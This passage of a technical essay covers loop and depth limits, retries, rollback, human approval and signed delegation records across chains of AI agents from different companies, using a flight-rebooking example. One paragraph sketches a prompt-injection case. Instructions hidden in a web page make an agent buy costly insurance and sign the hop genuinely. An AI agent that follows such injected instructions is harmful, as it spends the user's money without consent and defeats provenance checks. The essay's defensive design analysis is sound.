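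The frameworks report such failures in different ways, and some could mislead the next agent. LangGraph raises an error and doesn't return the work done so far, although a developer can save the state after each round and recover it. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user of OpenAI's framework describes being unable to retrieve work that the agent had apparently completed before it hit its turn limit.

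OpenAI lets developers replace the error with a prepared answer. Its example is a message that the agent couldn't finish within the turn limit and that the user should narrow the request. This is helpful to a person, but if B returned such a message to A as an ordinary result, A's model might narrow the request and start the whole chain again.

Another risk of CrewAI's approach is that an agent must give its best answer when it reaches its cap, and a guess can look just like a finished result. A guess may be acceptable in a research summary, but A shouldn't tell the traveller that a flight is booked when B ran out of iterations and guessed.

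A separate error code avoids this confusion. Narrative's *max iterations exceeded* documents one for a data company's agents, and a program can recognise it without interpreting any text. A2A has a general "failed" state for tasks but no specific error for an exhausted hop limit, so companies would need to agree on one. To be useful to A, the report should include:

- the reason for stopping, and which agent stopped, or a code for it if the company wants to hide its name;
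- every step that has already taken effect, such as a seat reservation, with its reference number;
- any deadline, such as the time at which the reservation lapses;
- whether the same request could succeed if someone sent it again.

### Retries that start a fresh count

Retrying is a natural response to an error, but it may give the task a new allowance of steps. The user who lost the agent's results caught the error and tried again, only to hit the same limit. Others raise the limit. LangChain advises developers whose graphs run longer than expected to check for infinite loops, and its example for complex graphs that need more steps sets the limit to 1,000. Narrative suggests a higher cap as one fix, but notes that each extra iteration runs another paid model job.

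Between agents, retries can turn a chain into a tree. Suppose A sets a hop limit of 5 and each agent tries a failed delegation twice more, the same number of retries that CrewAI allows by default after an error. Each request can now become three. If the last agent always fails because the hop limit has run out, the total is:

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 requests

These would cost $36.30, compared with 50 cents for a single attempt, even though every request stayed within the hop limit. The agents can prevent this by treating an exhausted limit as final. B should pass the error back to A without retrying, and only A should decide whether to start again. A work budget covering all attempts would be a second safeguard.

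A also needs to be careful when it receives no reply. Hermes waits 300 seconds for a reply by default. According to Nous Research, the software can store a later reply for the client to collect. So B might reserve the seat after six minutes, when A has already stopped waiting. If A resends the request without checking the old task, the traveller could end up with two seats.

A should first ask B for the status of the original task. If A resends the request, it should reuse the original message identifier so that B can recognise the duplicate. A can rely on this only if B's company has promised to check for duplicates, because A2A makes that check optional.

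### Undoing completed steps

If A decides not to continue, someone has to deal with the reserved seat. Sending new requests to cancel each step could be a problem, because the task has no hops left. A better method uses the error report, which returns along the chain and doesn't lower the limit:

1. A refuses to ask D and returns the error to C.
2. C has not approved any payment, so it has nothing to undo. It passes the error to B.
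3. B releases the seat, or holds it until a stated time, and reports this to A.
4. A tells the traveller what happened and what is still reserved.

Each agent undoes only its own work, so A doesn't need access to C's systems. But the method fails if B has crashed or no longer has a record of the task. It also can't reverse everything. An airline may refuse to refund a ticket, and nobody can recall an email that a customer has read.

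Agents can reduce the damage by leaving irreversible steps until last. B could place a hold on the seat, wait for C's approval, and only then buy the ticket. A hold that expires automatically protects the traveller even if every agent in the chain stops working. The old ticket should also stay valid until the new one is confirmed.

Frameworks help less with this than with limits. For example, OpenAI's framework can remove recently saved conversation items before certain retries, to avoid duplicates in the agent's history. This restores the agent's records but doesn't cancel a seat. B's developers have to write a cancellation for each kind of step and decide which steps can't be cancelled.

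### Asking a person

Instead of undoing the work, the software can let a person decide whether it should continue. LangGraph technically allows this if the developer has saved the run's state, because the run can resume from the last completed round with a higher limit, and B wouldn't need to search for the flight again. OpenAI's framework can pause for a person's approval, and it works with separate systems that preserve a task's progress through long waits and restarts.

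The pause should have a time limit. If A waits for the traveller, B waits for A and C waits for B, a traveller who has gone to sleep can hold up all three. Solace's mesh handles a related problem, where a task arrives through a channel on which no one can answer questions. A request for input then returns an error and a request for approval counts as refused, so the agents don't wait for a reply.

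The message also has to reach someone in time. Bubble, a service for building web applications, stops workflows that schedule one another too deeply. According to *infinite recursion protection*, Bubble then emails the application's administrators, but at most once a day, so a later failure may appear only in the logs. That may be fine for repairing a faulty program, but it wouldn't help a traveller whose seat reservation lapses in 30 minutes.

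People can also misjudge what they see, as Flux's owner did. Besides warning the traveller that the agents had reached a limit, A could explain that B is holding a seat until 14:30, that the new flight costs 140 euros more, and that the payments company is waiting to hear about a voucher. The traveller might settle the matter by answering one question, and A could then send the answer to C with a new hop limit.

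A is the right agent to ask the traveller, because it has already identified them. If C reaches the limit, it may have a record only of B sending the request, so it can't ask the traveller or check whether the person who eventually approves the payment is entitled to.

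## Who started the request

An agent that receives a task, or has to stop one, may need to know more than how many hops remain. It might ask:

- Has this request been here before?
- Which relays handled it on the way?
- On whose authority does it act?

If agent C receives a request with a hop limit of 3, C can tell from the limit only that the task can make two more hops. The limit doesn't show whether C has seen the task before, whose agents passed it on, or that a traveller is waiting for a flight. Without the starting value, C also can't work out how many hops the task has already made.

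A path record can show A its own name and the names of the other relays. But if the record is ordinary text, the agents that write it can falsify it. C could leave out B, add a bank that never saw the request, or write A's name into an unrelated request so that A refuses it as a loop. Even a complete and accurate record doesn't show what the traveller agreed to.

### Which Received lines can a receiver trust?

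Email has had this problem for decades, because anyone can type a Received line. Before sending a message, a fraudster can add false lines showing that it began at a bank and passed through two reputable servers. The first real server adds its own line on top, so the false ones underneath look like earlier history.

The receiver can trust the line its own server wrote. That line records the name the sending machine gave, which may be false, and the network address that machine connected from. The address is hard to fake because the two machines must exchange several messages before any mail passes between them.

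An investigator therefore reads from the top down and believes each line only if the server that wrote it is trustworthy. If a server is untrustworthy, its line and every line below it could be invented. For mail from a stranger, often the only reliable fact about its route before it arrived is the address of the machine that delivered it.

Agent A is in the same position. A2A requires A to authenticate C, so A knows who is calling. But A has only C's word for anything C reports about B, and what C reports about the traveller may just be what B told C.

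Many mail servers sign messages with DKIM, a standard that shows which domain takes responsibility for a message, but a mailing list that adds a footer usually breaks the signature. The signature also doesn't cover the address the message is delivered to, so a spammer who obtains one signed message from a reputable provider can resend it to a million people with the signature intact.

The IETF's DKIM working group has been developing a successor, DKIM2, since 2025. Under its drafts, each organisation that forwards a message signs the addresses it is sending from and to. The next forwarder must send from an address that matches the one it received the message at, so the signatures form a chain. A forwarder that changes the message also records how to undo the change, so that later servers can check the earlier signatures.

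A server could search this signed chain for its own address, much as it can search Delivered-To lines now. DKIM2 is too new for there to be evidence of how well such chains survive in mail systems worldwide.

### Signed calls and diverted calls

Telephone networks have more experience with signed identity. In SIP, the caller's number is a piece of text in the request, so for years fraudsters could write in a bank's number and have it appear on a victim's phone. The industry responded with STIR, a set of standards for signing the number, and SHAKEN, the rules phone companies follow to apply them. Large phone companies in the United States have had to use both on the Internet-based parts of their networks since June 2021.

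The caller's phone company signs a short token that contains the calling number, the called number and the time. It also states how much it knows:

- With full attestation, the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number.
- With partial attestation, it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number.
- With gateway attestation, it knows only where the call entered its network.

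An agent that knows only which company sent it a task could honestly give no more than the equivalent of gateway attestation.

If Anna diverts calls from her Leeds number to one in York, the token still names the Leeds number as the destination, so to the York phone company it looks copied from another call. An extension to STIR lets the Leeds company add a second signed token stating that it diverted the call from the Leeds number to the York one. The York company can then check both steps. If the Leeds company doesn't add the second token, a legitimate call still looks suspicious.

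Engineers also learned not to sign too much. The first standard for signing SIP requests, published in 2006, covered the body and other parts that B2BUAs routinely rewrite, so signatures often became invalid in transit. Its 2018 replacement covers little more than the two phone numbers and the time. Agents rewrite requests even more freely. If A signed "rebook this traveller's flight", its signature would not cover B's request to "approve a fare difference of 140 euros". A useful signature has to cover who delegated to whom and with what permission.

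A valid signature doesn't make a call welcome, either. A fraudster can rent a genuine number and make fully attested calls from it.

### The nested "act" claim

Programs often show their authority with a token, a small signed file that states what its holder may do. Under OAuth, an authorisation server issues these tokens. Each statement inside a token is called a claim.

The IETF's standard for exchanging one OAuth token for another, RFC 8693, defines an "act" claim for the agent that is currently acting. Earlier agents can appear inside it, one within another. When B calls C for the traveller, the claims could look like this:

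`"sub": "traveller", "act": {"sub": "B", "act": {"sub": "A"}}`

From this, C can see that the traveller is the subject, B is acting now, and A acted before B. But according to an IETF draft on actor chains, the standard makes earlier actors "informational only" and excludes them from access decisions. C may consider the traveller and B when it decides whether to approve the payment, but not A.

The caution is justified because C can authenticate B directly but relies on the authorisation server's record for A. However, the rule complicates loop detection. If A refused a request because its own name was among the earlier actors, a strict reader could call that an access decision.

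A repeated name may not mean a loop. Binula, a developer writing to the OAuth mailing list, described an actor that exchanged the same token twice, for example to reduce its permissions before calling another service. The actor's identifier then appeared twice in the nested claim, although the task had never left that actor. Binula asked whether servers should keep or merge these duplicates, which the standard doesn't specify. A loop check could ignore consecutive repeats such as A, A and examine only returns such as A, B, A.

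### The delegation_chain draft, field by field

In March 2026, engineers at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta proposed a more detailed record. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim called `delegation_chain`, a list with one entry for each hop, latest first. The engineers revised the proposal before posting it to the IETF in June as *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*.

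| Field in March | What it contains | Status in March | Change in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delegator_wit` | The agent that delegates | Required | Renamed `delegator_id` |
| `delegatee_sub` | The agent that receives the task | Required | Renamed `delegatee_id` |
| `delegation_timestamp` | When the server authorised the hop | Required | New rules on order and freshness |
| `delegated_policy` | Machine-readable rules on what the recipient may do | Optional | Any policy language allowed |
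| `operation_summary` | A description for people | Optional | None |
| `root_evidence_ref` | A pointer to the user's original consent | Required for the first delegation | Required there only if the system keeps structured evidence |
| `delegator_signature` | The delegating agent's signature | Recommended | None |
| `as_signature` | The authorisation server's signature | Required | None |

The June draft also adds an optional `scope` field, which lists the permissions for that hop.

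The agent and the authorisation server sign the same fields, so a dishonest server can't invent a delegation and an agent can't later deny one. If only the server signed, everyone would have to trust it.

This matters most between companies, which may each run their own authorisation server. When a chain passes from one company to another, the June draft has the receiving server sign the earlier records again. By the time the chain reaches C, the only server signature on A's record may be the airline's. If A had also signed the record, C could check it without relying on the airline, but A's signature is only recommended, so it may be missing.

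The authorisation server also signs the whole token, including the list, so an agent that deletes a record invalidates its own token. B would then lose its access to C, whereas mail servers and CDNs lose nothing when they delete path records. Tying the record to something the relay needs is probably the best feature of the design.

**Narrowing permissions.** In March, Liu and colleagues required each delegation to pass on a strict subset of the delegator's permissions, so something had to be dropped at every hop. This rule would end some loops without counting hops. Suppose the traveller gives A four permissions: to read the booking, search for flights, change the booking and approve a payment. B can then receive at most three, C two, and A one when the task returns to it. A can't delegate a second time, because the next agent would have to receive no permissions. In general, a chain that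 starts with n indivisible permissions can make at most n − 1 delegations.

Like Ehrlich and Blackman's rule about shrinking tasks, this rule fails if agents can shrink permissions in small steps, for example by cutting a spending allowance by one euro at each hop. It would also stop an agent with a single permission from delegating at all.

The June draft requires permissions to be equal or narrower. This is more practical, but it loses the proof that circular delegation must end, because C can now send A exactly the permissions that A gave B. Only the depth limit is certain to end the circle.

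Both versions recommend a default maximum of five hops. The authorisation server counts the records and refuses to add a sixth. As with a limit on Received lines, the count goes up, so the agents don't have to lower a number themselves.

Liu and colleagues support a limit because it prevents endless chains, keeps tokens small and simplifies checking. Each record adds 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five can add 5 KB, while web proxies commonly accept only 8 KB of headers.

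The June draft defines an error called `delegation_depth_exceeded`, the kind of specific signal A2A lacks. But under its section on depth, servers return the more general `invalid_grant`, which would make it harder for A to tell why a task had stopped.

The draft covers only linear chains. If B asks three agents, each can have a valid chain within the limit, but nothing in the chains adds up the total across all three. The version posted on 7 June 2026 is an individual submission, which anyone can make and which has no IETF endorsement. It expires on 8 December 2026 unless its editors replace it.

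### AIP and HDP

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a token that agents can extend without going back to an authorisation server. The person or system that starts the task signs the first block, which sets the permissions, a budget, a maximum depth and an expiry time. Each agent that delegates adds a block signed with its own key. The block names the next agent, gives a reason for the delegation, and may reduce the permissions but not widen them. The last agent can add a final block that reports the result and its cost.

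The default maximum depth is 3. If A signs the first block, then A, B and C reach that depth in one round of the travel example, so A can't delegate again. A also can't ask D about the voucher, which is the same drawback as with a hop limit of 3.

No agent can extend a token's expiry time, so it resembles IP's original time-to-live, which was measured in seconds. A token that lasts 30 minutes allows at most about 30 hops of one minute each. The clock also keeps running while agents are deadlocked, though someone still has to check it and cancel the waiting tasks.

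The budget is a ceiling on each token, not a running balance, so B can pass its full allowance to several agents at once. Prakash leaves it to other software to add up the spending.

Prakash measured AIP's overhead in a test where one agent delegated to another, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over ten runs, AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about 2.7 seconds, or 0.086 per cent. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five takes less than a millisecond. The test ran on a single machine, so it leaves out the delays of a real network. Still, signatures seem to add very little time compared with running a language model.

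AIP also rejected all 600 attacks in a test covering six kinds of attack, while ordinary signed tokens missed two kinds, delegating too deeply and leaving the reason blank. AIP's advantage here is unsurprising, because ordinary tokens have no rules about depth or reasons to enforce. None of the attacks sent a task back to an agent that had already handled it.

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) focuses on the person at the start of the chain. An HDP token records who authorised the task, what they asked for in their own words, and limits such as which tools the agents may use. Each agent then adds a hop with a summary of what it is doing. Every new signature covers all the earlier hops, so changing a hop invalidates the later signatures.

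In the current version, the issuer's key signs every hop, so a signature shows that the issuer recorded a hop by B, but not that B took part. When the agents belong to different companies, B and C must either ask A's issuer to sign each hop or hold its private key, which would let any of them forge the others' records. If the issuer does all the signing, it could detect when A's name came up again, but it would also learn about every agent in the chain.

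Dalugoda estimates that checking a ten-hop chain takes under 2 milliseconds, based on published speeds for the signature method rather than a test of HDP.

HDP has changed considerably since then. The fourth version of *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026), dated 6 October, makes the token purely a record for auditors. A service must not grant or refuse anything because of it, even if the token is missing or fails verification. So if the HDP record showed that A had already handled C's request, A couldn't refuse the request on that basis. A chain that exceeded its stated maximum number of hops would be something for an auditor to find later.

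The October draft also distinguishes a missing final hop from tampering. If C removes the latest hops, the shortened record still passes the check. A would recognise the identifier of a token it had issued, but a hop count would be too low. This version is also an individual submission, and it expires on 9 April 2027.

Other drafts compete with these. The IETF's *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) addresses the lack of signed evidence for earlier hops in the "act" claim, and a related IETF draft has each visible actor sign its own part. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers six profiles that differ in how much they disclose and prove.

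| Proposal | Who signs a hop | Default maximum | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delegation_chain`, June | The authorisation server, and preferably the delegating agent | 5 | 500 to 1,000 bytes a hop |
| AIP | The delegating agent | 3 | 340 to 380 bytes a hop |
| HDP, March paper | The issuer | None given | 4 to 8 KB for ten hops |
| Prasad and colleagues | The authorisation server, plus the agent in three of the six profiles | 10 | No figure given |

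If A's company and B's company adopt different formats, the chain will probably break between them, as loop checks did between CDNs before they had a shared header. Few deployed agents sign anything yet. Dalugoda cites a survey of 30 agent systems in which only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

### A valid chain can still be a circle

Suppose A, B and C all follow the June version of `delegation_chain`, and C sends the whole task back to A. A receives a token with three records: A to B, B to C, and C to A. Its software makes the following checks:

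- The signatures are genuine.
- Each agent that delegated the task is the one that received it in the hop before.
- The times are in order.
- No hop widened the permissions.
- Every agent's identity is still valid, and the traveller hasn't withdrawn consent.

The token passes every check. Liu and colleagues include no check for an agent that appears twice, so A could accept the task and ask B again. The loop would end only when C asked for a sixth record.

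The June draft's formula for checking neighbouring records against each other also has the names the wrong way round. In the draft's example of a chain from A to B to C, the formula compares A with C and rejects the chain. Taken literally, it would accept only a task that two agents kept passing back and forth. This should be easy to fix, because the explanation beside the formula describes the correct rule and the March version states it correctly.

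AIP's six delegation rules don't include a test for repeated agents either. The draft's defence against replayed tokens also doesn't help in the protocol by Prasad and colleagues, because a loop produces a new step with a new signature each time, so the server has no basis for treating it as a copy.

A loop test would be simple to add, because A could search the signed records for its own identifier. The signatures would show that nobody had planted the identifier to provoke a refusal. A would still have to compare the two requests, since C might only be asking about the voucher.

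### Did the traveller want this?

A signature can prove that the traveller approved something, but what an agent later does can be far from what was approved. In an example from the June draft by Liu and colleagues, the user presses a button to confirm "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart". Two hops later, an agent is checking the stock of a particular item. The token includes a note that the user said "manage cart" and that an agent took this to include inventory operations.

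That interpretation is harmless and worth recording. But if an agent decided that "deal with my cancelled flight" included buying a hotel room, it could record that decision in the same way. The signatures would show who made the decision, but not that the traveller agreed with it.

Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Suppose B has permission to buy travel extras, and instructions hidden in a page cause it to buy expensive insurance. B delegates the purchase to an insurer's agent and signs the hop with its real key, so every check succeeds. Dalugoda acknowledges that HDP can't detect when a genuine agent records a misleading summary, and Prakash likewise treats misuse within an agent's permissions as something AIP can't prevent.

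In the June version of `delegation_chain`, the authorisation server can pause and ask the user to approve a delegation, for instance when it involves an unfamiliar agent, a risky operation or another company. A traveller who saw a second request to let C consult A might well realise that something was wrong. But every hop in the travel example crosses a company boundary, so the traveller could face a prompt for each one and soon start approving them without reading them.

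It makes more sense to decide when to ask for the traveller's approval based on a request's consequences than on its hop count. The traveller doesn't need to approve C's question about a voucher, but should probably be asked to approve a fare increase of 140 euros. C could then see from the signed chain that the traveller approved that amount.

### When C sees only B's name

In one variant of the travel example, C doesn't know that A or a traveller is behind the request. This can happen for two reasons, and the remedies address only one of them.

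B's authorisation server may deliberately hide the earlier agents. Prasad and colleagues provide a profile for this that discloses only the current actor, so C sees only B. They warn that this isn't enough for decisions that depend on the rest of the path. But their tokens also carry a workflow identifier, which the authorisation server creates at the start and every later exchange preserves. If A stores the identifier, it can recognise the task when C sends it back, even though C doesn't know that A was involved.

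Alternatively, B may use its own company's account with C. B then does not need the token it got from A, so it starts a new chain with itself at the beginning and a new workflow identifier. When C consults A, the records show only B to C and C to A, all correctly signed. Although no agent has lied, A finds no sign of its earlier involvement.

A signed chain tracks a permission, not a task. If B needs the traveller's permission to act, the permission usually accompanies the task, but when B can act on its own authority, the task can continue without it. To trace the task then, the companies would have to agree that B copies the original identifier into its request even when it pays with its own account. B has less reason to comply in that case because it doesn't risk losing access.

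### Hiding names without hiding loops

Companies and users have legitimate reasons to object to every agent revealing the whole chain. For example, the airline has reason to hide its payments company from A if A's company also works for the airline's competitors. Liu and colleagues note that a complete chain exposes the relationships between agents, which may be sensitive among competitors.

The traveller has more to lose. A chain that names a person, an airline and a hospital's booking agent could reveal an illness to a payments company that only needed to approve 140 euros. A user's name can also spread to every company later in the chain. Liu and colleagues suggest giving each company a different pseudonym for the user, so that two companies can't easily match their records.

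Under the March version of HDP, an agent can remove the traveller's details before passing on the token, but then the main signature no longer verifies. An issuer that wants both privacy and a valid signature has to use a meaningless identifier instead of the name from the start.

However, the three questions need different amounts of disclosure. To approve the payment, C needs proof that someone with authority over the booking agreed to it, and a pseudonym may be enough to identify that person. A complete list of relays is mostly useful after something has gone wrong. Each company could keep its own part of the record and disclose it in a dispute, much as a phone company knows a caller's number even when the caller hides it from the person they are calling.

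Finding a loop requires no names at all, since the coded path records described earlier are enough. A simple version can also lead A to the right case:

1. Before A sends the task to B, its software creates a random 128-bit number and stores it with the traveller's case.
2. It adds the number to a list that travels with the request. B and C copy the list and add numbers of their own.
3. When a request arrives, A searches the list for any number that it has issued.

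If A finds one, it can tell that the task has returned and which case it belongs to, so it can compare C's question with what it asked B. Guessing the number is practically impossible because there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. But C could copy the number into an unrelated request, so A should check that the request fits the stored case before refusing it.

The list still reveals roughly how many agents have handled the task. B could add a few dummy numbers to obscure this, but these would count toward any limit other agents set on the list's length.

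A single workflow identifier is more compact, but it can raise false alarms when a task branches. Suppose C and the partner airline's agent both request an exchange rate from the same currency agent. The currency agent receives the same identifier twice, although neither request has passed through it before. With separate marks, it would find none of its own numbers on either list and would answer both requests.
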